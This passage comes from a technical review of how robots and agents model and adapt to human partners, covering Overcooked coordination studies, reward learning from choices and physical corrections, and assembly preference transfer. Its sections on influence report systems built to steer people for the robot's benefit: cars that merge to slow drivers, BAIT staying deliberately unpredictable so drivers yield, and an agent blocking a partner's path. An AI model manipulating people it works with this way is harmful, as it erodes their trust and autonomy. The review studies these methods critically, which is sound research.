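The guarantee covers how well the agent predicts its partner's actions, not how many dishes the two deliver together. It therefore doesn't support the team's conclusion that, even with an entirely new kind of partner, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the closest known type.

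An agent can correctly identify what its partner is doing and still respond poorly. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that use a large language model to choose among skills such as chopping or washing up. In the Open kitchen, one such agent identified the partner's current skill correctly 78% of the time, but in 41% of the decisions where it was right, it chose or continued a skill that didn't complement the partner's. The paper's own agent, which interrupts its current skill when the partner's actions contradict a confident belief, was barely more accurate, at 79%, but made this mistake in only 20% of such decisions. Ni and colleagues similarly found that a Bayesian method for choosing among specialised policies picked the ideal teammate's action more often than their own method did, yet earned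 less on average.

### The user study

The 119 participants in the TALENTS study each played three four-minute games in one of three kitchens. Their partners were TALENTS, GAMMA, and a single policy trained with the whole population of simulated cooks. Like TALENTS, GAMMA learns an embedding of the simulated cooks, but it uses the embedding only to generate more varied practice partners for a single policy.

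Teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either GAMMA or the single policy (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = 0.003). People also rated TALENTS as more fluent and trustworthy than the single policy, but the researchers report no such advantage over GAMMA. They excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks, which left fewer than 119 participants to analyse. The degrees of freedom imply 86 for the scores and 64 for the ratings. The F value implies that the choice of agent explained about 6% of the within-person variation in score, a modest effect.

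The study supports tracking the partner's type over using one policy for everyone. It doesn't show that tracking types is better than tracking an embedding, because none of the agents tracked an embedding.

Discrete types don't always help. In an earlier study, *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022) clustered recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked and trained a policy for each cluster. Their agent mixed these policies according to how well each predicted the person's recent actions. With 125 participants, it raised scores in two of five kitchens compared with a policy trained on all the recordings together, but made no significant difference in the other three. Zhao and colleagues think the policies for different types behaved much alike in those three kitchens.

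A useful list of types separates partners who require different responses. Ni and colleagues apply this principle when clustering agents by swapping partners between pairs that trained together. If two pairs each earn 200 points before a swap and 180 after it, their similarity is 180/200, or 0.9, and they probably belong to the same type even if their movements look very different.

### Tests with simulated partners

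In November, the TALENTS team also tested the three agents with 12 simulated cooks that none of them had met. Each cook had preferences for certain jobs, such as washing plates, built into its training rewards. When the agents had trained with other cooks of this kind, they scored:

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
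| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS did best in three kitchens, though only narrowly in Ring. In Forced Coordination, where the division of work is fixed, the single policy did best. The researchers suggest that TALENTS learned less there because many of its generated practice partners were too unskilled to earn rewards.

TALENTS's advantage over GAMMA was less consistent in Goel and colleagues' independent test. TALENTS scored higher in six of nine combinations of kitchen and partner group, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about half the time. But three of its wins were by nearly 300 points or more, while its largest loss was by 105.

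Another method, E3T, came closer to TALENTS in performance. It predicts the partner's next actions without sorting partners into types. In preliminary tests by the TALENTS team, TALENTS averaged 606 and E3T averaged 549, a gap of only about 1.5 standard errors.

Papoudakis and colleagues' experiments with LIAM come closer to comparing the two representations. Discrete labels for the partner's policy worked about as well as LIAM's detailed predictions only in the game where the policies were clearly distinct, so labels seem to be enough if partners fall into separate groups.

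### Data, speed and other costs

Types can require very little data. Nikolaidis and colleagues found four types in demonstrations from 15 people. Types made by clustering an embedding still require all the data that the embedding needs. TALENTS's initial games amount to between 33 and 47 hours of play, and its cooperator then trains for 40 million timesteps, which take about a day in a simulator but would take 46 days at the speed people play. Designers can avoid needing this data if they can describe the possible partners themselves. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a partner by a list of yes-or-no abilities, which its agent infers from a few tasks without any earlier training population. No published study seems to have given a typed model and an embedding the same data.

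How quickly a robot identifies its partner also depends on where it looks. With an explicit list of types, it can calculate in advance where they would behave differently. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) applies this to hide-and-seek: the robot tries to observe the hider at places where the candidate strategies diverge most. In the trials with a physical robot, a researcher steered the hider, and the robot caught it in 27 timesteps on average. The method assumes that the hider keeps one strategy for the whole game. A robot with only a learned vector has no such list, although a designer could train it to seek informative situations. PACE, a method that rewards the agent for identifying its partner, scored only 313 in the TALENTS team's preliminary tests, which the team attributes to PACE needing more than one game to form a belief.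 These results compare whole systems, so they don't isolate how the representation affects speed.

Neither approach guarantees calibrated uncertainty, where a robot is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. A robot that keeps a belief over types can be confident in the wrong type if the right one is missing from its set. RILI and MeLIBA produce standard deviations or variances, but these also depend on training partners who may be unlike the next one. No study appears to have measured which approach is better calibrated.

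Discrete types are easier to interpret if the designers define what each one means. Ni and colleagues' agent infers the type by predicting named intentions, such as picking up an onion. They compared sets of 44, 11 and 6 intentions with a version that predicts six basic actions, such as moving left. Average scores were similar, with the more detailed intentions doing slightly better, so making the types interpretable didn't lower performance. TALENTS's clusters have no names, and someone would have to watch many games to describe them. Even then, a cluster might combine cooks who dislike washing plates with cooks who are bad at it, because the autoencoder learns only to predict actions, so knowing a partner's cluster doesn't provide an estimate of their preferences.

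LILI and RILI need only a single pass through a trained policy to choose an action. TALENTS also runs its decoder once per type at every timestep, which is manageable for 11 types. Sagheb and colleagues found that planning with a full belief over hidden variables takes much more computation. No study seems to have timed a typed model against an embedding on the same task, but Goel and colleagues measured how much a belief over skills can reduce replanning. With one group of partners in the Open kitchen, their agent replanned twice per game and scored 1,533. Replanning every ten timesteps took 43 replans and scored 1,490.

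### From kitchen games to physical robots

In most of these games the agent sees the whole kitchen, but a robot often loses sight of its partner. Yang and colleagues point out that different behaviours can then look the same, so the encoder gives them overlapping vectors. Clustering those vectors would presumably merge the types too. The team tested the agents with 12 unseen simulated partners in a kitchen game with a restricted view. GAMMA scored 163 in the Open kitchen, compared with 142 for FCP, which trains with a finite population of partners. In the other three kitchens the two were within about two points of each other, so the continuous embedding offered little advantage there.

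Yang and colleagues' own method, PIP, trains one encoder on both agents' combined views, then trains a second to reproduce the first one's output from one agent's view alone. PIP also maintains a belief about where the partner has gone and what they are likely to do. It scored 249 in the Open kitchen. Types can help when an agent's view is restricted, too. Ni and colleagues' method matched or beat a single policy in all seven of their kitchens.

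Real people are also less orderly than simulated cooks. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 15 people playing Overcooked 225 times and found that the players often departed from the plan their model ranked highest. The researchers estimated ability substantially better when they compared each person with a varied set of reasonable plans instead of just that one. A designer who writes one behaviour model per type could run into the same problem.

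Physical collaboration also raises difficulties that don't arise in a game with discrete moves. When two robots handle the same object, each needs to know what the other's joints can do, so *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) infers joint and velocity limits. People who work with a physical robot care about safety and effort, which a game score doesn't measure. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), participants felt safer when they had full control of the robot than when it tracked their changing intentions, although full control was more tiring.

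No study appears to have compared discrete types and learned embeddings on the same physical robot. Results from games suggest that different types should call for different robot responses, and that the robot should allow for partners who switch types. But the size of an improvement in Overcooked is a poor predictor of how much a robot arm would improve.

### When each choice is better supported

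A short list of types is the better-supported choice when people follow a few distinct strategies that require different responses, especially if the designers have only a few dozen recordings or someone needs to inspect the robot's belief. If people may change strategy during the task, fixed share is a small addition, with α set to roughly how often they switch.

An embedding is better supported by the evidence when partners vary continuously and a simulator can provide thousands of interactions. In RILI's circle task, for example, the target's step could be any size within a range. LILI and RILI also work when the robot can't see the partner's actions, whereas TALENTS requires the robot to see them. Clustering the embedding makes sense if a simulator is available, the partner stays in view, and the vectors form well-separated groups. Designers should still test the cooperator with a single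 type, since adaptation may not help in a kitchen like Forced Coordination.

For the tower task, a list of three rules would cover all the simulated partners that Parekh and Losey used, but not the participant who worked inwards from the ends. RILI also failed to handle that participant's order of blocks.

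## Using the model to adapt to or influence the partner

Once a robot can predict its partner's next strategy, its simplest objective is to choose the best response to it for that interaction. The robot can also act to keep the partner's strategy the same next time, which makes later predictions easier, or steer the partner towards the strategy that will earn the robot the most reward in the long run.

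These objectives can require different actions even when the robot's model is perfect. Suppose the person in the tower task dislikes being crowded. If the gripper finishes less than 5 centimetres from their block, they pick one of the five blocks at random next time; otherwise they take the same block again. The robot loses a point for every centimetre between the gripper and the block, and earns 20 whenever the person takes the block at 40. It can tell from its rewards afterwards which block they took.

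| Objective | What the robot does | Reward per interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Best response now | goes straight to the person's block if it can predict it, and otherwise to the middle | −2.2 on average |
| Stable strategy | stops 5 centimetres from the block every time | −5, or 15 if the person started with the block at 40 |
| Long-run reward | crowds the person until they pick the block at 40, then stops 5 centimetres from it every time | 15 eventually |

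The best-response robot often matches the person exactly, but after every match the person moves to a random block, which the robot then has to guess. The stabilising robot avoids this guessing but is usually left with a block that earns no bonus.

LILI optimizes for long-run reward, while its no-influence variant chooses the best response to the partner. Sagheb and colleagues similarly call a robot's policy influential if it earns more expected reward than the robot's initial policy and causes the person to behave differently, whether or not the person benefits.

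### Rewarding the robot for a stable partner

A robot with an accurate model of how its partner's strategy changes would do best to steer the partner for long-run reward. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, accept this but argue that such a model is often impractical to learn, because the robot would have to learn both how every strategy leads to the next and how to respond to each one. If the robot can keep the partner to a single strategy, it has only one response to learn.

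Their method, SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent), keeps LILI's encoder and decoder but changes the reward to

R_total = (1 − w) · R_task + w · R_stable, where R_stable = −d(zᵢ, zᵢ₋₁)

Here d is the distance between the strategy vectors that the encoder predicts for two consecutive interactions, and w is the weight given to stability. The policy takes both vectors as inputs, since its reward depends on both. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the continuous vectors with a small set of categories, so that R_stable is 0 if the category stays the same and −1 if it changes. This gave a more consistent signal, because even a small error in estimating a continuous vector looks like a change of strategy.

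The stability reward depends on the encoder's prediction, which is based on the robot's own experience. A person who took orange at first because they liked it and later because their shoulder hurt would count as perfectly stable.

Stabilising the partner's strategy does not hurt the robot's long-run performance if the partner can settle on a strategy that is at least as good for the robot as any other. In most of Wang and colleagues' simulated tasks, the partner's strategies were equally good for the robot. In their version of the circle task, the target stayed where it was if the robot finished outside the circle and otherwise jumped to its next position. In a driving task, the robot could stabilise the other driver's strategy by moving into the left lane early, after which the driver kept to the right in the next interaction.

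Across seven such tasks, SILI earned about as much task reward as an oracle that could see the partner's strategy, and more than LILI or SAC. It was the only method that learned to avoid every collision in the driving task. In one version of the circle task, the robot started close to two positions where the target wouldn't stay and farther from one where it would. SILI learned to use the distant position, while the other learning methods chased the target between the nearby ones.

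A robot that maximises long-run reward may not learn to stabilise its partner even when doing so would increase that reward, though in principle it should. In one communication task, the robot had to reach one of three landmarks, and a speaker used a code to tell it which one. If the robot passed near the speaker, the code stayed the same; otherwise it changed half the time. SILI learned to make this detour after about 250 interactions. LILI began to make it only after about 1,250, then stopped because the detour reduced its reward before it had learned to use the stable code. SILI even outperformed the oracle, which could see each new code but still had to learn what the messages meant. The robot could observe when the code changed in this task, so the result supports the stability reward but not the learned vector.

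In a circle task with three positions, the robot learned to stabilise the target if the weight w was at least 0.4, and earned the most task reward with w between 0.4 and 0.8. Above 0.8, it kept the target still but failed to approach it. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and reducing it once the partner is stable.

All these partners followed scripts that included a simple way to keep them still. In Parekh and Losey's later tests, where the partner's rule could change, SILI did little better than SAC. An action that keeps a partner still under one rule may make the partner move after the rule changes.

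### Learning influence from recorded data

LILI and SILI practise with their partners for thousands of interactions, which is hard to ask of people. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) avoids this by training agents only on recordings of people playing Overcooked with each other.

Learning from a fixed set of recordings has a well-known problem. The agent may overestimate the value of an action that nobody tried, and it can't test that action to find out. Hong and colleagues used conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty to the critic's usual error:

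α · [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_recorded) ]

Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward after action a in state s, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If there are two possible actions, and the estimate is 5 for the recorded one and 9 for one that nobody tried, the bracket equals about 4. It falls to about 0.7 if the two estimates become equal. Training therefore lowers the estimate for the untried action unless other evidence supports it.

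An agent can still learn a new way to influence people by combining parts of different recordings. In one recording, a player picks up a plate by mistake and puts it down on a counter. In another, a player abandons their current job to use a plate that happens to be nearby. Neither player was trying to influence anyone, but the critic can link the first recording to the second and assign a high value to putting a plate near the partner when the goal is to get the partner to serve the soup.

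Hong and colleagues tested this in a kitchen game that gave double reward if the human player delivered the soup. They trained the agent on recordings of 25 long games in which nobody had that objective. The agent put a plate near its human partner and went to fetch ingredients, and the partner dropped an onion to serve the soup. The researchers checked that this sequence did not occur in the recordings. With ten human players, the agent outscored two agents that imitated the recordings and one that had practised in a simulator with a population of artificial partners.

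A second experiment added a latent strategy. An encoder summarised the last four states as eight numbers, and a decoder used them to predict the person's next action. The encoder updated these numbers during the game, whereas LILI holds them constant for a whole interaction. Soups made only of tomatoes earned double, and the agent learned to block its partner's path to the onions until the partner appeared to be heading for the tomatoes. It scored higher than both an offline version of LILI and an agent that received the same history but was not separately trained to represent the partner's strategy.

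To check whether the improvement came from influence, the researchers paired the agents with a scripted partner that always picked onions. All the agents then performed about equally, so the best one wasn't just better at cooking. However, this partner also gave the agents nothing to adapt to, so the test can't distinguish influencing people from responding better to what they were already doing. Hong and colleagues also report that reward was much higher in the last 100 timesteps of a game than in the first 100. Some of that rise would happen anyway, since each game starts with no soup cooking. The onion and tomato example is more direct evidence of influence, but it comes from a single game.

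### Influence fades as people learn

A person who meets the same robot repeatedly can learn what it is likely to do. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested how this affects a common method of influencing drivers, which treats each encounter as a Stackelberg game. In such a game, one player commits to a plan and the other chooses the best response. The car looks for the plan a that maximises

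R_robot(a, h(a)), where h(a) is the response that maximises R_person(a, h)

The car earned more reward when the person drove more slowly and lost 10 in a collision. In its model, the person wanted to drive fast but would lose 100 in a collision. Under these assumptions, merging in front of the person makes them slow down, so the car keeps merging.

Forty-five people took part online, where they watched an animation of each encounter and chose whether to yield or try to pass. Another ten drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone met the autonomous car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout.

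On the highway and at the intersection, the online participants passed the car significantly more often in their last encounter than in their first. There was no significant increase at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded to begin with. The ten drivers also got significantly farther along the road by the end in all three settings. Some had learned to change lanes before the car could block them.

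The drivers had practised without the autonomous car until they reached expert-level scores, but they might still have become better at the simulator. A stronger control would have included a group that met a car not designed to slow them down. Participants also earned points for the progress that the car was designed to prevent, which put the two in direct conflict. Influence might last longer if people benefited from it.

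Sagheb and colleagues proposed three ways to make the car harder to anticipate. The simplest adds random noise to the car's actions. Another rewards the car for trajectories unlike its earlier ones, and the third rewards it for keeping the person unsure about its objectives, such as how much weight it gives to avoiding a collision.

### A model of how people's reactions change

The unified framework that Sagheb and colleagues published in 2025 treats fading influence as a modelling problem. It describes the person with three equations:

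person's action: a_H = π_H(s, z)

next strategy: z′ = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)

next reaction rule: φ′ = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

Here s is the visible state of both agents, and a_R and a_H are the robot's and the person's actions. The strategy z determines what the person does now, and φ is the rule by which they react to the robot. Because g_l depends on a_R, the robot can change both what the person does next and how they react to it later. The robot can see s but not z or φ, so the problem is a MOMDP, and the robot uses g_s and g_l to project its belief about z and φ forward.

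The slower variable matters when a useful habit ends after repeated use. Suppose the person in the tower task copies the robot's last choice until the robot has taken the same block three times in a row. After that, they ignore the robot and always take the block at 0. The robot again earns 20 when the person takes the block at 40, which they are about to do.

A robot that assumes the person will always copy it will keep taking the block at 40. It earns 20 three times, then loses 40 when the person goes to 0. Even if it then immediately learns to match them, it earns nothing more, so its total after 12 interactions is 20. A robot that models φ can repeat a round of three interactions, taking the block at 40 twice and then the one at 30. Its rewards are 20, 20 and 10 in the first round and −10, 20 and 10 in each later round. After 12 interactions its total is 110, and the person is still copying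 it.

#### How the earlier methods follow

The Stackelberg game is a special case in which z is the robot's own planned sequence of actions and φ is absent. The model assumes that the person can see this plan and choose the best response to it. The robot also knows the plan, so nothing is hidden and the MOMDP becomes an ordinary MDP. This makes the problem much easier to solve, but the robot needs to know the person's reward function and cannot represent a change in how they react.

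The simplifications that lead to methods like LILI and RILI include planning as if the robot will discover every hidden variable at the next step. This is the QMDP approximation, which chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ b(x) · Q(x, a)

where b(x) is the robot's belief in the full state x, and Q(x, a) is the value of action a if everything is visible from then on.

Suppose the person always takes the same block, which is equally likely to be at 10 or 30. If the robot holds its gripper at 20 for the whole interaction, it receives a reward of −10 either way and learns nothing. If it holds the gripper at 25, it receives −5 or −15, which also averages −10, and learns which block the person takes. A full planner chooses 25 because the robot can then match the person in every later interaction. QMDP rates the two positions equally because it assumes that the robot will know the block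 next time whichever it chooses. A robot using QMDP could therefore stay at 20 forever, and it would do so if moving to 25 took any effort.

Other planners deliberately seek information. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* scores each state by how much the candidate goals disagree about the person's next action:

M(s) = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ), summed over all pairs of goals

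Here πᵢ gives the probabilities of the person's next actions if they have goal i, averaged over several ways of pursuing it, and D measures the difference between two distributions. In the earlier tower example, after the robot takes orange, an accommodating partner and one set on their own choice both take orange with probability 0.9, so D is 0 if their probabilities for the other blocks also match. After the robot takes green, the accommodating partner takes green with probability 0.8 and the other partner with probability 0.3. If we count only whether the partner takes green, the total-variation distance is 0.5, so green is again the more informative choice. The robot balances this score against progress on the task, and it influences people only to learn their goal.

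#### Simulated drivers

Sagheb and colleagues compared their full model with the Stackelberg car on a simulated highway. At first, the simulated drivers responded to the car. If it had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters, they became more aggressive and acted as if the car would respond to them. A collision made them defensive again. Over 100 encounters per driver, the full model slowed the drivers more and had fewer collisions than the Stackelberg car. The full model also influenced partners more often than a learned latent method in a lane-passing task and a robot-arm task, as it had in the circle task.

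The highway result shows that a second variable is useful when people's reactions change in the way the model assumes. The designers defined φ as whether the driver was leading or following, and the simulated drivers switched between exactly those two roles. Real people may change in ways the model doesn't include.

### Tests with a drone and a simulated car

In a drone study, eleven people walked back and forth across a room to collect blocks and build a tower, while the drone crossed their path to check blocks elsewhere. Solving the full model would have taken too long, so Sagheb and colleagues used an approximation that considers one update of the robot's belief and adds a reward for keeping the person unsure about the drone's objectives. In practice, the drone switched at random between yielding only when the person was very close and yielding from farther away, while the Stackelberg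 drone always yielded at the same distance.

Each participant met each drone 25 times. The less predictable drone spent significantly less time reversing to let people past, which the researchers interpret as more influence. But reversing time also depends on the drone's own rule, since a drone that waits until someone is very close will reverse less even if people walk the same way. With the Stackelberg drone, reversing time rose between the first and last eight encounters, but not significantly, so the study gives little further evidence that influence fades. The statistical test treated hundreds of crossings as separate data points, although they came from only 11 people.

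In a larger study of the full model, 20 people drove a simulated car on a highway and at an intersection, and met three versions of the autonomous car 30 times in each place. One used the Stackelberg method, one added random noise to it, and one used the full model. At first, all three could slow people or make them yield. By the end, people had found ways around the first two, while the car with the full model still often crossed the intersection ahead of them. Averaged over all encounters, people made significantly less progress with the full model in both places. The full model also had fewer collisions at the intersection, but on the highway it had about as many as the noisy car.

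These tests treated repeated encounters with the same person much as the drone study did, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty. The survey, which has one set of answers per person and car, agrees with the driving data. Participants said they changed their driving more in response to the full model and found it harder to predict than either alternative, including the car with random noise. A little noise in the steering doesn't hide a car's overall plan. The same car both modelled φ and was hard to predict, so it is unclear how much each contributed to its advantage.

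### Balancing influence against trust

If a robot keeps its influence by being unpredictable, people may stop trusting it. BAIT, a lane-merging method that Mun and colleagues introduced in July 2026, is meant to control the trade-off between influence and trust. Its slow variable φ represents the driver's belief about the robot, from 0 if they expect it to be assertive to 1 if they expect it to yield. The fast variable z again represents the weights the driver gives to different concerns.

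#### The particle filter

BAIT's two-layer particle filter keeps 20 guesses about φ and, for each of these, 50 guesses about z. At every timestep, the guesses about φ drift slightly, with a small chance of a reset to a random value so that the filter can recover from a mistake. Each guess about z moves towards a target that depends on the φ above it:

z′ = z + 0.5 · (target(φ) − z) + noise

For example, suppose a driver who thinks the robot will yield has a target weight of 0.8 on making progress, and the current estimate is 0.2. Ignoring noise, the estimate rises to 0.5 after one step and 0.65 after two. The filter can therefore represent someone whose driving changes within seconds even though their opinion of the robot changes slowly.

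The filter weights its guesses about z using the driver's last five actions, with recent ones counting more. It weights each φ by the combined success of that φ's 50 strategies and by the positions of the cars. The positions count only when the cars are within 25 metres of each other and the robot is ahead, because normal driving in other positions is weak evidence of who will give way.

#### The sampling planner

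To choose an action, BAIT generates 100 candidate five-step sequences and predicts how the driver would respond to each. It gives more weight to sequences with a lower cost. If a sequence is too likely to cause a collision or fail to complete the merge, BAIT adds a penalty large enough to effectively remove it.

The remaining cost depends on φ and its entropy H, which is 1 if the driver has no idea whether the robot will yield and 0 if they are certain:

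influence cost = 0.8 · (1 − H)² + 0.2 · φ²

trust cost = 0.9 · H² + 0.1 · (1 − φ)²

The costs for three beliefs show how differently the two modes behave:

| Driver's belief that the robot will yield (φ) | Entropy H | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

In influence mode, the robot tries to keep the driver unsure whether it will yield, with a slight preference for seeming assertive. In trust mode, it tries to make clear that it will yield. The BAIT-adapt version can switch modes between merges. It uses influence mode if fewer than 60% of its last five merges succeeded or if φ is above 0.7, and returns to trust mode once neither condition holds.

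The planner takes about 0.11 seconds per step. It saves time by following only the average estimates of φ and z into the future, instead of considering everything the robot might observe. As a result, it does not account for what an action could reveal about the driver, much as in QMDP.

#### Predictable but assertive

Mun and colleagues tested BAIT with 30 simulated drivers over 20 merges each. Drivers who made more progress had yielded less. Drivers made much more progress with the trust-only version or a Stackelberg car than with the influence-only version, and their progress with BAIT-adapt was in between.

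The influence version is less predictable than the trust version and also tries to seem more assertive. To separate these effects, Mun and colleagues tested a robot that tried to be both predictable and assertive. The drivers' total progress was 1,963 with this robot, almost the same as the 1,958 with the trust version and well above the 1,534 with the influence version. The researchers conclude that drivers kept yielding to the influence version because it was unpredictable, not because it seemed assertive.

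That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the simulated drivers were programmed to behave this way. They became cautious when the entropy of their belief was high and aggressive when it stayed low for several steps, whether or not they expected the robot to yield. The test shows that BAIT can exploit such drivers, but not that real people react the same way to predictable but assertive cars, since only simulated drivers encountered that version. A real driver who is sure that a car won't yield might well give way.

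#### What people thought of it

Thirty people then drove against all three versions, completing 20 merges with each, and rated them on scales from 1 to 7. The median ratings were:

| | Trust only | Influence only | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Comfort | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Discomfort | 3 | 5 | 5 |

People made the most progress against the trust version, and their progress increased as they learned that it would yield. They made significantly less progress against the switching version, which did not differ significantly from the influence version on this measure (p = 0.81). People trusted the switching version significantly more than the influence version, so switching seems to recover some trust without making the robot much worse at merging.

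The switching version recovers only part of the trust, however. Its median rating of 3 is below the middle of the scale, and people found it as tense or unsettling as the influence version. They also found it harder to anticipate than the trust version, with medians of 4 and 6 respectively. The study did not include the Stackelberg car or the full model from 2025. Mun and colleagues left out their closest Stackelberg comparison because it had performed like the influence version in simulation, but that doesn't show whether people would have trusted the two equally.

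BAIT-adapt also controlled a real car, a small electric vehicle that merged in front of a human-driven one in ten successive encounters. The human driver consistently yielded. The test shows that the controller is fast enough for a real vehicle, but is too small to show how people in general would respond.

Designers would have to rebuild BAIT's model of the person by hand for a different task. The simulated drivers updated their beliefs with the same formula the robot used to interpret the cars' positions, which probably made the drivers easier to track. It is unclear how well the estimates match real drivers, since nobody can observe a driver's φ directly.

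Lane merging is also a task in which the other driver's hesitation helps the robot. A driver who is unsure what the robot car will do may hold back, which clears the lane. A person building a tower with a robot has no reason to respond to uncertainty by doing what the robot needs. If the person were trying to match the robot's block, unpredictability would make that harder.

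## Estimating what the partner wants

The vectors in LILI and RILI help a robot predict its own rewards. A robot can instead estimate the partner's reward function, which describes how much the person values each possible outcome, and use it to plan when the table is rearranged or the job changes.

Designers start by choosing features, the measurable aspects of an outcome that the person might care about, such as a block's colour or how far away it is. A neural network can replace a hand-written list. The designers then assume a rule for how the person chooses, usually the Boltzmann rule or something close to it. The robot adjusts the weight of each feature whenever the person gives it evidence by choosing something, pushing the robot's arm, comparing two options or saying what they want. It then plans the actions that score best under the current weights.

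### Learning two weights from one choice

Suppose that in the tower task the value of a block to the person is

U = w_colour · (1 if orange, otherwise 0) − w_reach · distance

with the distance from the person in tens of centimetres. The robot has no reason to expect a liking for orange, but it assumes that people avoid long reaches, so it starts with w_colour = 0 and w_reach = 0.5. The person then passes over a green block 10 centimetres away and takes an orange one at 30.

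Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the robot had given the orange block a probability of only 27%. Averaged over the two blocks, it expected 0.27 of an orange block and a reach of 15.4 centimetres. To make the observed choice more probable, it changes each weight in proportion to the gap between the choice and this average:

change in weights = step size · (features of the chosen block − expected features)

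With a step size of 0.2, w_colour rises by 0.2 × 0.73, or 0.15. The reach was 14.6 centimetres longer than expected, so w_reach falls by 0.2 × 1.46, or 0.29. The robot changes both weights because a single choice can't show whether the person likes orange or simply doesn't mind reaching. Swapping the two blocks helps to separate these explanations:

| What the person does | w_colour | w_reach |
|---|---|---|
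| Nothing yet | 0 | 0.50 |
| Takes orange at 30 over green at 10 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| After the swap, takes orange again | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| After the swap, takes green instead | 0.02 | −0.05 |

If the person takes orange again, the weight on colour keeps rising and the weight on reaching partly recovers. If they take green, the weight on colour falls back close to zero. The estimate is still rough after two choices. With weights of 0.22 and 0.35, the robot ranks a green block at 10 centimetres above an orange one at 20, although the person has already shown a stronger preference for orange than this ranking implies.

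The choice rule can also be wrong in a way that more data of the same kind won't correct. If the person is copying a robot that keeps taking orange, for example, the weight on colour will keep rising. To avoid this, the designers would need to add a feature for matching the robot's last choice, and the robot would have to vary its own choices.

### Learning from a push on the arm

A person who pushes a robot's arm may be correcting it. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, studied a robot that treats pushes as evidence about the person's reward function. Their robot carries a cup of coffee along a planned path ξ_R. When the person pushes, the robot spreads the effect of the push smoothly along the rest of the path to get ξ_H, the path it assumes the person wanted. The choice rule gives ξ_H a higher probability if it earns more of the person's reward,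 and a lower one if it required a bigger push:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, w) ∝ exp( w · Φ(ξ_H) − λ · ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖² )

Here Φ(ξ) is the total of each feature along a path, and λ sets how much people avoid effort. The effort term doesn't depend on w, so it drops out when the robot looks for the best weights, which leaves

w ← w + α · [ Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R) ]

where α is the step size. If the push brings the cup closer to the table, the weight on being near the table goes up. The robot then replans the whole path, so it keeps the cup low after the person lets go.

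Losey and colleagues make this fast enough for a moving arm by keeping a single best estimate of w instead of a belief, and by using the QMDP approximation, so their robot never acts just to gain information. In a small simulation, where they could also run a planner with a full belief, the fast method had a normalised regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for the full planner.

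Ten people tested the method on a seven-jointed arm that began each task with the wrong objective. They had to teach it to keep a cup upright, carry it lower or avoid passing over a laptop. People had to push harder and for longer with the comparison robot, which gave way to a push and then returned to its original path. On a seven-point scale, they rated the robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 with learning and 1.7 without it. They did not find the learning robot more predictable. The analysis of force and time appears to have counted all 120 trials as independent, but the survey, which has one score per person and robot, also favored the learning robot.

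#### When a push changes too much

A push rarely changes only one feature of the robot's motion. Someone who pulls the cup down may also tilt it, and the robot then changes its weight on tilt as well. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a version that updates only the weight on the feature the push changed most. In simulation, a person who kept accidentally pulling the cup towards their body had to correct this version in 3.6 timesteps on average, compared with 5.2 for the version that updated every weight.

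The results with twelve real participants were more mixed. When the robot had the wrong weights for both height and tilt, updating one feature at a time gave a more accurate final estimate. When only the height weight was wrong, updating one at a time protected the weight on tilt but learned the height weight less well. In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people felt they had less to undo. However, they didn't spend less time or use less force correcting the robot.

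Updating one feature at a time assumes instead that each push is meant to fix a single thing. Both versions also treat successive pushes as independent, an assumption that *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) drops. The method seems to tolerate some departures from its choice rule. In the small simulation, when the simulated person guided the arm back to their preferred path instead of choosing pushes as the rule predicts, a robot using the method still did far better than one that didn't learn. But even these pushes moved the arm towards what the person wanted.

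In both user studies, the experimenters chose the objective and showed participants the path they were supposed to teach, so they had a correct answer to measure against. They could not have had one for people's private preferences. The studies therefore show that a robot can recover an objective that someone is deliberately trying to convey, but they provide less evidence about how it would do with someone who hasn't settled on what they want.

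### Carrying preferences to a longer assembly

If a reward estimate describes what someone wants, it should remain useful when the task changes. Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues tested this in *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (2021) by using a short assembly to predict how people would build a model airplane. The short task had six steps and took about four minutes, while the airplane had 17 steps and took about nine.

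The two tasks share no parts, so the features had to describe both. Two of them record whether an action uses the same part or the same tool as the one before. The other four describe when people do demanding work:

early effort = (1 − progress) · effort

late effort = progress · effort

Progress runs from 0 to 1 over the task, and each formula applies separately to physical and mental effort. Participants rated the effort of every action. Inverse reinforcement learning then found weights that explained the order of their actions in the short task, and the same weights predicted each next action on the airplane.

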